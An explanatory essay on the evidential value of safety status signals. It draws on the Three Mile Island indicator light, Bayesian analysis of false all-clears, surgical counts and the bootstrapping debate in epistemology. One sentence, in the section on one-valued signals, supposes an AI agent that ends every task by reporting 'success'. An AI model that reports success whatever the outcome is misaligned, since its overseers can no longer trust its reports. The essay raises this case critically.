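# Can a safety system's own status signal be trusted without an independent check?

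## What a status signal reports and what it leaves out

A safety system is meant to keep some condition true, such as that no coolant is escaping from a reactor, that no train is entering an occupied stretch of track, or that last night's data exist in a second copy. That condition is the *protected state*. Most such systems also report on themselves through a *status signal*, which can be a light on a panel, a flag in a program, a log entry or a message. The people in charge seldom see the protected state itself, so they use the signal to decide whether to step in. They therefore need to know how strong the signal is as evidence, and when they need a second way of finding out. Operators' excessive trust in one indicator light contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

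### The relief valve

In a plant like Three Mile Island's Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, high-pressure water carries heat from the reactor core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure in the reactor's circuit steady. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opens when the pressure gets too high. If that valve sticks open, operators can close off the same outlet with a second valve, the block valve.

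On 28 March 1979 the unit was running at 97 per cent of full power. At 36 seconds after 4 a.m., the feedwater pumps began to stop. The turbine shut down automatically, and the water around the core, which could no longer shed its heat, grew hotter and expanded. Pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal, and the relief valve opened as designed. Steam and water ran through a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, leaving only the heat of radioactive decay to remove.

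Thirteen seconds into the accident, pressure had fallen to 2,205 pounds per square inch, the point at which the relief valve should have closed. The electric power that opened the valve shut off as intended, but the valve stayed open. A light on the control panel showed that the power was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

The relief valve had stuck open at the same unit about a year before, and the plant's owners added the light afterwards, presumably to show the control room what the valve was doing. But they connected it to the order sent to the valve, not to the valve itself, so a valve that was ordered to close and stayed open would produce the same light as one that had closed. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with reactors from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers.

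Several other readings contradicted the light. One emergency procedure listed a drain-pipe temperature of 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of about 230°F that morning, and the recorded data went as high as 285°F. He discounted these readings because the valve had just opened, so he expected the pipe to stay hot for a while. The pipe also ran hot on ordinary days because the relief valve or one near it leaked slightly. Temperatures had been well above 130°F for weeks, and no one had closed the block valve.

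At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building. Four minutes later a disc on the overfilled drain tank burst, and the temperature and pressure inside the building rose. Soon afterwards an operator, Edward Frederick, learned by telephone that an instrument in the neighbouring building showed more than six feet of water in the sump. He checked the control-room computer, which showed the same level, but he still did not know where the water was coming from.

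The rising water level in the pressurizer seemed to confirm what the light indicated. Water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam was pushing the remaining water up into the pressurizer, but the operators concluded from the rising level that the system held plenty of water. They had been trained never to let the system fill completely, so they cut the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the relief valve and a drain line that the operators had deliberately opened.

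The leak lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes. During a conference call at about six o'clock, Leland Rogers, the supplier's representative at the site, asked whether anyone had shut the block valve. His colleague in the control room did not know and sent someone to find out. The operators closed it at 6:22, but it is still disputed whether Rogers's question was the reason. Frederick, one of the operators, testified once that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing the valve, and another time that the operators could think of nothing else to try.

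### What the Kemeny Commission concluded

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the indicator light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators relied on the light, believed the valve was shut, and did not heed the other indications.

The report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) traces the accident's fundamental causes not to the light but to poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to pass on the lessons of earlier incidents, and behind these to the attitudes of the industry and its regulator. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve, for instance, did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve. Other investigations had blamed "operator error". The report accepts that the accident would have stayed small if the operators had left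 the emergency cooling on, but adds that this "does not speak to the fundamental causes of the accident".

The control room made matters worse. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the trivial ones. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the panel when the first alarm sounded, told the inquiry he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed.

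The misleading light contributed less to the damage than the story usually suggests. The inquiry found that full emergency injection would have prevented core damage even with the relief valve stuck open, so the light alone was not enough to wreck the reactor. But while the operators believed the relief valve was shut, they had no reason to close the block valve, which would have stopped the leak at once. That belief also gave them a reason to attribute each hot pipe and wet floor to something else.

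### From demand to protected state

The light correctly showed that the power had gone off. The error lay in what the operators concluded from that, because several separate events have to follow before their conclusion is true. An *all-clear*, a status signal that the protected state holds, summarises that whole series of events, wherever in the series its sensor sits.

| Link | At Three Mile Island | What a correct reading here leaves open |
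|---|---|---|
| Demand | Pressure falls to the point where the relief valve ought to close | Whether anything ordered it to close |
| Command | The power that opened the valve goes off; **the light took its reading here** | Whether the mechanism moved |
| Actuator movement | The mechanism that works the valve goes to its closed setting | Whether the valve itself followed |
| Final position | The valve rests on its seat | Whether it seals, and whether coolant has another way out |
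| Protected state | No coolant is escaping | Nothing further |

A *command signal* shows that a person or system has ordered an action, but not whether the action happened. At Three Mile Island, operators used a light to check the position of a valve, but the light was a command signal. To conclude from it that no coolant was escaping, they had to assume that every step after the command had worked, and nothing on that part of the panel tested that assumption.

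A sensor on the actuator would have removed one of these assumptions. It would have revealed the fault if the actuator had jammed. But if the actuator had moved and the valve had still stuck, a light wired to the actuator would have misled the operators just as the real one did.

A sensor on the valve stem would have revealed the failure in either case. This is called *direct indication*, a signal from a sensor on the equipment itself rather than from the command sent to it. American regulators required it for relief valves after the accident. It would very probably have changed what happened that morning, since the operators knew what the block valve was for and needed only a reason to use it.

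Even so, the valve's position does not establish whether coolant is escaping. In the weeks before the accident at the same plant, the drain pipe ran hot because a valve was leaking slightly. If it was the relief valve, a stem sensor could have shown it closed throughout while a little coolant escaped past it. After the block valve stopped the flow at 6:22, a sensor on the relief valve's stem would still have shown it open, although no coolant was leaving by that route.

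A reading taken further along the chain rests on fewer assumptions about the machinery, but it may be harder to interpret, so the last link is not necessarily the best place to take it. The operators had readings from the last link or very near it: the hot pipe, the burst disc and the water in the sump. These were more direct evidence of escaping coolant than any valve position could be. But while the light had a plain meaning, which was wrong, each of these readings had several possible explanations, and it took some reasoning to get from six feet of water in a sump to a particular valve.

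### How failure detectors fail

A status signal is wrong if it gives an all-clear when the protected state does not hold (a *false all-clear*) or a warning when it does (a *false alarm*). As the operators read it, the light at Three Mile Island gave a false all-clear for more than two hours.

Computer scientists have general terms for the same problem. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. The failure is *signalled* if a checking mechanism in the system detects the loss and issues a warning, and *unsignalled* otherwise. The mechanism can itself fail, either by signalling a loss of function that has not occurred, which is a false alarm, or by giving no signal when function has been lost, which leaves the failure unsignalled.

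A system with a failure detector has two things that can go wrong instead of one. A valve can stick, and the warning light that should report it can fail to do so. Adding the light therefore doesn't rule out an unnoticed failure, and part of that risk now depends on whether the light itself works.

The relief valve's failure to close was unsignalled in this sense, since nothing on the panel warned that the valve was open. The loss of coolant did set off a warning, the sump alarm at 4:11, but nobody in the control room understood it. The classification by Avižienis and colleagues depends on whether a warning signal goes out, so it does not cover a warning that goes out but is lost among a hundred others.

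A false all-clear differs from an unsignalled failure because it assures the user that all is well, rather than just giving no warning, and the user may stop looking as a result. On a panel with a single warning lamp, the two can have the same effect, because people take an unlit lamp to mean that all is well. They differ wherever a system can also give no reading.

A false alarm usually sends someone to check, so it tends to be discovered, whereas a false all-clear gives nobody a reason to check and can last until the damage shows in some other way. But false alarms waste effort and change how people treat true ones. One shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit in the Three Mile Island control room. The drain-pipe readings had become less effective as warnings in a similar way. They were not strictly false, since something really was leaking, but weeks of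 high temperatures with no bad outcome had taught the crew to expect them, so the heat looked familiar on the one morning when it meant an open valve.

Avižienis and colleagues also judge failure against the function a system is supposed to perform, not against the written description of that function. Equipment can therefore meet its specification in full and still fail its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. If the specification for the light was "show whether the order to close has gone out", the light met it, but the operators needed an instrument that showed whether the valve was closed. Testing the lamp, the wiring or the power supply against that specification would not have shown that the specification was wrong.

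### The question

A status signal that is right most of the time is still worth having, because nobody could run a reactor or a large computer system by inspecting each part in person. The difficult question is when an all-clear alone justifies acting as if the protected state holds.

An operator at Three Mile Island could reasonably have thought that the relief valve was probably shut and closed the block valve anyway. Cutting back the emergency cooling on the assumption that the relief valve was shut was a much larger step than believing the light. Avižienis and colleagues quote the original definition of dependability as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted", and they define trust as accepted dependence. They add that a system's dependability should suffice for the dependence that others place on it. Whether a status signal is good enough therefore depends on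 the decision it is used for. A light may be adequate for deciding whether to send a technician that morning but inadequate for deciding whether a reactor core needs water.

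## How much an all-clear is worth as evidence

How far people should rely on an all-clear depends on how much risk remains after the signal gives it and on what they could lose if it is wrong. They can calculate the remaining risk if they know how often the protected state fails and how the signal behaves when it does.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. If the protected state fails 1 per cent of the time, the odds of "unsafe" are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule revises those odds after a reading:

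odds of unsafe after an all-clear = odds of unsafe before × P(all-clear if unsafe) ÷ P(all-clear if safe)

The last two terms form the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a reading if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of one tenth cuts them to a tenth of what they were.

A signal that people will tolerate almost always gives an all-clear when conditions are safe. The value of an all-clear as evidence therefore depends mainly on the false all-clear rate, which is the probability of an all-clear when conditions are unsafe.

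Suppose the state is unsafe 1 per cent of the time, and the signal shows "safe" in 99.9 per cent of safe cases and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. In 100,000 readings, the signal shows "safe" in 98,901 of the 99,000 safe cases and 100 of the 1,000 unsafe ones. Of these 99,001 all-clears, 100 are false, so an all-clear lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 990.

Changing the two error rates one at a time shows how unequal their effects are:

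| False all-clear rate | False-alarm rate | Risk after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 990 |
| 10% | 0% | 1 in 991 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 892 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 9,891 |

Eliminating false alarms barely changes the risk that remains after an all-clear, but cutting the false all-clear rate to a tenth cuts that risk to about a tenth.

The starting odds also matter. If a system is unsafe half the time, an all-clear from the original signal would leave a risk of about 1 in 11. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that people who disagree about the starting odds can often agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data. Two engineers may disagree about how often relief valves stick and still agree, from the wiring diagram, on what the light will show when one sticks.

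### Signals that can show only one value

Now suppose that the signal shows only whether the command was sent, and that in every unsafe case the command was sent but the equipment did not carry it out. The signal then shows "safe" all 100,000 times, and 1,000 of those all-clears are false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the risk stays at 1 per cent.

A reading supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, so a signal that can take only one value can't support any hypothesis. In *What is Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a person whose retina ended up in the same state whatever light entered it would be blind. Similarly, a lamp wired permanently on is no evidence that a system is safe, and an AI agent's report of "success" is no evidence that a task succeeded if the agent ends every task that way.

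A command signal can still reveal faults earlier in the chain. If no command to close had been sent in half of the unsafe cases, the light would warn operators in that half, and the risk after an all-clear would fall to about 1 in 199. At Three Mile Island the command had been sent, so the light should not have changed the operators' confidence that the valve had shut. They should have based that confidence on the valve's history and the hot drain pipe.

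Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare these signals, because the one that always shows "safe" is right 99 per cent of the time and the much better one in the first example is right 99.8 per cent of the time. The useless signal also never gives a false alarm, because it never gives a warning. A false-alarm rate is measured in safe conditions and a false all-clear rate in unsafe ones, so neither can be worked out from the other. A year without a false alarm is compatible with any false all-clear rate from zero to 100 per cent.

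### A measured case: the surgical count

Surgical staff count sponges, needles and instruments before and after an operation, and treat matching numbers as an all-clear that nothing is left in the patient. *Retained surgical sponges, needles and instruments* (Hariharan and Lobo, 2013) reviews an analysis by Egorova and colleagues of 153,263 operations, in 22 of which an item was left behind. The count was off in 17 of those 22 and matched in the other 5, so it gave a false all-clear in 23 per cent of the operations where an item was left behind. The false-alarm rate was only 0.7 per cent.

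These figures put the risk of a retained item at about 1 in 7,000 before the count and about 1 in 30,000 after a correct one. A discrepancy multiplies the odds by 113, whereas a correct count divides them by a little over 4, so a discrepancy is far stronger evidence than a correct count. The review's figure of 100 per cent for the chance that a patient with a correct count is clear is rounded, and it is high mainly because retained items are rare. A team that wrote "correct" every time without counting would be right for 99.986 per cent of patients.

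Even the 23 per cent is probably too low, because a retained sponge may cause no symptoms for years and some false all-clears never reach the records. At the Mayo Clinic, where staff began to X-ray patients routinely after operations on body cavities, Cima and colleagues found 34 retained items in 191,168 operations. The count had been correct in 20 of the 34 cases (59 per cent). On those figures, a correct count lowers the risk of a retained item only from about 1 in 5,600 to about 1 in 9,500.

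Some sources give higher figures. *Retained surgical sponges*, a descriptive study of 319 reports from 2012 to 2017, found that staff had recorded the count as correct in 199 of the 247 cases where they made one (80.6 per cent). In OR Manager's *Beyond sponges*, the surgeon Verna Gibbs puts the share at 80 to 100 per cent. But collections of retained-sponge reports tend to leave out sponges that a count caught in time, which raises the apparent rate. The most important figure for judging an all-clear is hard to estimate even for a procedure that hospitals perform every day.

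### When a check is worth its cost

Let *r* be the risk that remains after the all-clear, *L* the loss if the state is unsafe and nobody notices, *c* the chance that a further check catches the fault, and *K* the cost of checking, including any time wasted on the check's own false alarms. Without the check, the average loss is *r* × *L*. With it, the average cost is *K* plus *r* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, provided that finding the fault in time prevents the whole loss. The check is therefore worth making when

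*r* × *L* × *c* > *K*

Here *c* is the check's detection rate for faults that the signal has already missed, so it is lower than the check's usual rate if the check and the signal share a weakness.

Suppose a fault would cause a loss of $1 million and a check catches nine faults in ten. After an all-clear from the first signal, the remaining risk is 1 in 990, so the check saves $909 on average. That easily justifies paying $50 for a technician to glance at a gauge, but not $5,000 for a shutdown and inspection. If the signal reports only the command, the risk is still 1 per cent and the same check saves $9,000 on average, which justifies the inspection too.

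The same rule applies to the surgical figures. Dividing the cost of a check by *r* × *c* gives the cost of preventing one accident, which has to be less than the loss from that accident for the check to be worthwhile. In AORN's *No sponge left behind* (2009), Scott Regenbogen, who co-wrote a study of the available systems, says that preventing one retained sponge costs $95,000 with bar-coded sponges, $720,000 with radio-frequency tags and $1.4 million with X-rays. He compares these with liability costs of more than $200,000 per incident. If $200,000 is the whole loss, only bar-coded sponges cost less than the loss they prevent.

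X-rays look more cost-effective where the risk is higher. A case-control study by Gawande and colleagues, which Hariharan and Lobo also review, found that emergency surgery raised the risk about 8.8 times. Dividing $1.4 million by 8.8 gives a rough estimate of $160,000, which is below the liability figure. This agrees with a decision analysis that favoured routine X-rays over relying on the count after emergency open-cavity operations, summarised in the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *X-ray of patients undergoing emergency surgery is cost-effective*.

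A check can also be worthwhile when it nearly always finds nothing. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Counting surgical sponges and instruments can prevent some being left*, only 1.6 per cent of count discrepancies mean that an item is in the patient, and each discrepancy adds $932 to the cost of a heart-bypass operation. X-rays miss 10 to 25 per cent of retained items. Even if they miss 25 per cent, a search saves about $2,400 on average, given a $200,000 loss for each retained item, so it pays for itself. Keeping the incision open also carries a risk, which reduces the benefit.

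Trusting the signal alone is rational when an independent check would cost more than the expected loss it would prevent. This is more likely when the hazard is rare, the signal seldom misses it, the loss would be modest, or the check is expensive or poor. Trusting the signal is also rational when no result of the check would change what anyone does.

At the other extreme, acting at once may be better than checking. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without further tests. A test is worth doing only in between. The less expense and risk of harm a treatment involves, the lower the upper threshold. Closing the block valve at Three Mile Island involved little of either,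 so a fairly weak suspicion would have justified it.

Such models usually treat a test's error rates as fixed. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that this leads to too little testing, because many tests give a reading on a scale and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A pressure alarm is similar, since engineers can set it to trip earlier, which causes more false alarms but fewer false all-clears.

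### When the probabilities are unknown

All of this seems to require numbers that nobody has, especially for rare failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculate that observing one failure would take more than a million years on average when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

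False all-clears are also hard to measure, because only unsafe cases can reveal them. The statistical "rule of three", which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies to drug trials, sets the 95 per cent upper limit on an event's probability at 3/*n* if the event never occurs in *n* trials. To show that a signal's false all-clear rate is below 1 per cent, it would therefore have to detect 300 unsafe states without a miss. That takes about 30,000 readings on a system that is unsafe 1 per cent of the time, and about 2 million operations at the surgical rate of 1 in 7,000. Engineers can shorten the wait by creating faults on purpose, but this tests only the kinds of fault they think of.

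The objection is right about precise figures, but they often aren't needed to make the decision. In the $1 million example, the $50 check is worth its cost if the signal misses more than about 0.55 per cent of unsafe states, and the $5,000 inspection only if it misses more than about 55 per cent. An engineer who knows only that the rate is between 1 and 50 per cent can therefore decide to make the $50 check and skip the inspection.

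An assessor with less complete knowledge can reason from the worst case. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) let an assessor state only the beliefs that strong evidence supports, such as the probability that a failure rate lies within a given range. They then find which complete set of beliefs consistent with those statements gives the most pessimistic prediction.

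A simple version works for the signal in the first example. Suppose the engineer is 90 per cent sure that the false all-clear rate is at most 10 per cent and knows nothing else about it. In the worst case, the rate is 10 per cent with probability 0.9 and 100 per cent with probability 0.1, which averages 19 per cent. The risk after an all-clear is then about 1 in 520, and both decisions stay the same. But Salako and Muhammad stress that the most pessimistic beliefs for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another, and that assuming failures are independent can distort the result a good deal even when the assumption is only slightly wrong.

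Worst-case reasoning is less useful for deciding whether to skip a check when the potential loss is enormous, because the break-even miss rate may be far lower than tests can establish. If the loss is $1 billion, skipping the $50 check makes sense only if the signal misses fewer than about 1 in 180,000 unsafe states. A manufacturer might claim a miss rate of one in a million, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. In the paper's example, the reported risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the true risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than reported.

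The same reasoning applies to a light on a panel. If an engineer allows a 1 per cent chance that the light is wired to the command, and every fault comes after the command, the false all-clear rate to use is about 1 per cent, ten thousand times the manufacturer's figure. Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty can in general lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but when the stated probability is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Not knowing how a signal fails is therefore usually a reason to check it when the stakes are high.

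Rough estimates are unavoidable. Huw Price notes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the engineers who raised concerns about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on, and that someone also had to judge the risk of doing nothing. Price considers the worry that a large enough imagined loss could justify almost any precaution, which applies to the rule for checks as well. Writing about AI, he answers that the worry is irrelevant when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. A 1 per cent chance that a light is wired to the wrong thing is not tiny, so the same answer applies to it.

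The chance of a hidden flaw never falls to zero, but Ord and colleagues show that a second, independent argument reduces it. A sensor on the valve stem would provide an independent check on the light at Three Mile Island, since its reading does not depend on how the lamp is wired.

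## Whether a signal's own record can show that it is reliable

A status light's past record can show that it is reliable only if someone found out by other means that the light was right. If the light was the only source of information, its record is just a list of what it showed. Where no second sensor exists, people still tend to judge a signal by its past, and a light that has been right for ten years seems to deserve more trust than one installed last week. Philosophers use the word *bootstrapping* for relying only on information from a source to conclude that the source is reliable.

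### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel set out the standard example in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). Roxanne drives a car with a working fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think that it works and none to think that it doesn't. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, adds that she can't see into the tank and can't remember whether she filled it recently. Each time she looks at the gauge, she reasons like this:

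1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge's reading matches what is in the tank.

On other days the needle points to "¼" or "½", and she reasons in the same way. After ten days she goes on:

4. The gauge has matched the tank every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Hardly anyone thinks Roxanne has learned anything about her gauge. She based her belief about the tank on the gauge's reading and then compared that belief with the same reading, so the two were bound to match.

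Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Roxanne is certain to record a match each day whether the gauge works or is broken, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the matches don't change the odds. If she began by thinking the gauge as likely to be broken as not, she should still think so after ten days or ten years of matches.

Checking the gauge against a dipstick would change this. Suppose the gauge has five possible readings, a broken gauge shows one of them at random, and the dipstick is accurate. A working gauge always matches the dipstick and a broken one matches it a fifth of the time, so each match multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 5. Three matches multiply the odds by 125, and ten by nearly 10 million. A single mismatch would show that something was wrong.

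The operators at Three Mile Island could have kept a log like Roxanne's. If they had written "light off, valve shut" every time the light went off, the light and the valve would have matched in every entry, including the one for the morning of 28 March 1979, when the valve was stuck open.

### Reliabilism and easy knowledge

The example matters to philosophers because every step in it seems justified on some plausible theories of knowledge. Vogel aimed it at *reliabilism*. In the simple form that Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* discusses, reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it, whether or not the person knows that the process is reliable. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. The remaining steps use deduction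 and ordinary induction from a track record, which reliabilists also usually accept.

Titelbaum notes that nobody in the debate holds the theory in quite this simple a form. Reliabilists normally add that a belief loses its justification if the person has evidence against it. This condition doesn't help here, because Roxanne has no evidence against her gauge. She only lacks evidence for it, and counting that against her would mean abandoning the main idea of reliabilism.

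Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory that allows *basic knowledge*, not just reliabilism. Kallestrup's *Bootstrap and rollback* (2012) defines basic knowledge, for the reliabilist, as knowledge that someone has because a process is reliable, without first knowing that it is. Cohen called the result the problem of easy knowledge, and it arises even without a long record. If Roxanne can know from the gauge alone that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", she can deduce after a single glance that the gauge is not wrong today, which seems far too easy a way to rule out a faulty gauge.

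Cohen supported this by examining theories one at a time, which, as Titelbaum points out, is not a general proof. The obvious remedy is to require grounds for thinking a source reliable before anyone relies on it, but those grounds must also come from some source. James Van Cleve concluded in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, and he preferred to accept bootstrapping.

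### Which step goes wrong

Those who reject Roxanne's conclusion have to say where her reasoning fails. Nobody disputes that she can read the needle, which leaves four places.

| Step | What it assumes | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 2. The tank is full | A source can justify a belief before anyone has reason to think it reliable | Barnett; Crispin Wright, in the case of gauges |
| 3. Today's reading matches | Someone justified in a belief is also justified in what plainly follows from it ("closure") | Philosophers who deny closure |
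| 4. Every reading has matched | Ten justified beliefs add up to one justified belief in all ten | Jonathan Weisberg considers this option without endorsing it |
| 5. The gauge is reliable | A perfect record supports reliability | Weisberg, in his main proposal |

Weisberg's main proposal, from 2010, is a limit on inductive reasoning called "No Feedback". Roughly, a person may not use intermediate conclusions to give a final conclusion more support than the original evidence gives it. Roxanne's original evidence is a list of needle positions, such as "full, ¼, ½", which on its own gives no support to the conclusion that the gauge is accurate. The support appears only once she has turned each position into a "match", and under No Feedback she may not count it.

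This describes the mistake well, but banning the inductive step does not block a version Titelbaum constructs, which uses no induction. Suppose Roxanne somehow knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. One match is then enough for her to deduce that it is always right. Barnett reports that Weisberg, answering an objection of this general kind, allowed that step 3 might have to be rejected instead.

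Rejecting step 3 means saying that Roxanne justifiably believes the tank is full and sees that the gauge reads "full", but is not justified in believing that the reading is correct. One defence is that justification depends on which possibilities she is considering. While Roxanne is wondering how much fuel she has, she considers only cases in which the gauge and tank agree. When she starts to wonder about the gauge, she also considers cases in which they disagree, and her earlier justification doesn't cover those. Barnett finds this position hard to hold, because it is difficult to say how Roxanne could reasonably remain undecided about something she can see must be true given what she justifiably believes.

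The objection to step 4 is that small risks accumulate. A reader can be justified in believing each sentence of a long book and still expect a mistake somewhere. But over ten days this matters little. Barnett calculates that a gauge with a 99.9 per cent chance of being right each time would be right all ten times in 99 per cent of cases. Step 5 also looks sound if the earlier steps stand. A gauge that picked one of five readings at random would be right ten times in a row only about once in 10 million tries, so anyone who really had grounds to believe in ten matches could not reasonably doubt the gauge.

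Barnett therefore argues that Roxanne's mistake is trusting the gauge in the first place. On this account, a person is justified in trusting a source only if they already have justification for thinking it reliable, and Roxanne has none. Using the gauge's readings to assess the gauge involves no special error, because she shouldn't have relied on them to judge the fuel level either.

Barnett also rejects ignoring unverified signals. Suppose a source that answers yes-or-no questions is equally likely to be always right or to be guessing. The chance that its next answer is correct is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50%, or 75 per cent, and one should be 75 per cent confident in that answer if yes and no were equally likely beforehand. Any higher confidence reintroduces some bootstrapping. Over a long run of questions, the source will be right either nearly every time or about half the time. Someone who is 90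 per cent confident in each answer must therefore be 80 per cent confident that the source is always right, although nothing has happened to raise that figure from 50 per cent.

Under this rule, a driver or operator can let an unverified light shift their opinion a little, in proportion to how reliable they think such lights are, but cannot count the light's own record as evidence that it is reliable.

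### When a process is right for the wrong reason

Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* develops another defence for reliabilists. Bootstrapping leads to the conclusion that a gauge is reliable whether or not the gauge works. Because it often produces false beliefs, it is itself an unreliable process, so a reliabilist can reject Roxanne's conclusion.

Vogel had anticipated this defence and raised three objections. The first was that if each step is reliable, it is unclear how the whole process could fail to be. Weisberg's No Feedback rule addresses that. The second was that one can make almost any process look reliable or unreliable by describing it more narrowly or more broadly. Briesen replies that reliabilists have to solve this problem anyway. For example, someone who recognises a maple through a window is using good eyesight, but is also "classifying a tree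 behind a solid obstruction", which sounds unreliable. The third was that reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer the sceptic. Briesen replies that they need it only to show that their beliefs about the world are justified, and that the beliefs can be justified without it.

Even if these replies succeed, calling the process unreliable misses part of what is wrong with it. In a fleet of 1,000 cars with one broken gauge, Roxanne's method would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. But like the signal that always showed "safe", it would never detect the broken gauge.

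### Investigations that cannot come out badly

Titelbaum builds a diagnosis around this failure to discriminate. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

- Beforehand, the investigator has no justification for believing the hypothesis.
- The investigator knows in advance that the investigation will give no justification for rejecting it.
- The investigator also knows that, if the hypothesis is true, the investigation will justify believing it.

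Roxanne can predict on the first morning that she will record every reading as a match. Under a theory that lets her reasoning succeed, if the gauge works, she will end up justified in believing so, and if it is broken, she will never find out. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows an investigation like this, apart from odd cases such as memory loss. He links this to Karl Popper's demand that a test should be able to refute a theory, and traces the idea back as far as Francis Bacon.

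His own example is a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is the ladies' man he is rumoured to be. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The jester obeys, and every story he tells happens to be true. But the king could have predicted that he would hear convincing stories either way, so it would be absurd for him to treat them as proof of the rumour.

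Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it, because the process by which people know that they are conscious can't give a negative result either, yet seems perfectly good. Titelbaum replies that people are already justified in believing they are conscious before they investigate, so that case doesn't meet the first condition. Roxanne does start without justification for trusting her gauge, as does an operator testing an unfamiliar alarm.

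Titelbaum says one way for a theory to avoid no-lose investigations is to hold that people can always tell when they lack justification for a belief. If that were true and Roxanne's gauge were broken, she would notice at the end of the ten days that her record had failed to justify trusting it. She knows that a working gauge would have given her that justification, so she could conclude that hers was broken, and the investigation would have had a negative result. Titelbaum suggests that being able to tell when the result is negative may be part of what makes a check independent.

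The same test applies when someone asks a source directly whether it is reliable. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. Carol meets a man who is equally likely to be either. If he says he is a knight, the chance that he is one rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because half the fools would have said no. His statement is some evidence, though weaker than his word about a stranger, which would have a 75 per cent chance of being right. But if every fool claimed to be a knight, the figure would stay at 50. Similarly, a device's report that it is "working normally" is evidence only if a faulty device would be less likely to report it.

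### A needle that stays at "full"

A signal's past readings can sometimes give good reason to doubt it. Suppose Roxanne drives 300 miles without stopping for fuel, and the gauge reads "full" the whole way. Even without a dipstick to check the tank, she now has good reason to think that the gauge has jammed.

Suppose that 1 gauge in 100 jams at "full", and that a working gauge has 1 chance in 1,000 of giving these readings, perhaps because she is wrong about the distance or someone topped up the tank while she slept. A jammed gauge is certain to give them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000 to 1 in favour of a jam, which raises the probability of a jam from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

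Roxanne's old method would have counted every one of those readings as a further match. She now compares the same readings with her knowledge that engines burn fuel and that she has driven a long way. That knowledge did not come from the gauge or require a second instrument in the tank. Titelbaum sees that such patterns would matter, so he removes them from his version of the story by having Roxanne's brother drive the car or add fuel each day before she looks.

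A record can also count in a gauge's favour. If the needle falls steadily over the 300 miles, it hasn't jammed. But a gauge that reads a quarter of a tank too high would fall just as steadily, and Roxanne would run out of fuel with the needle at "¼". The drive can reveal only faults that would have changed the pattern of readings. Similarly, if a database grows every day but its backup log shows exactly the same file size every night, that is cause for concern. Even if the logged sizes grow as expected, they don't prove that anyone could restore the files.

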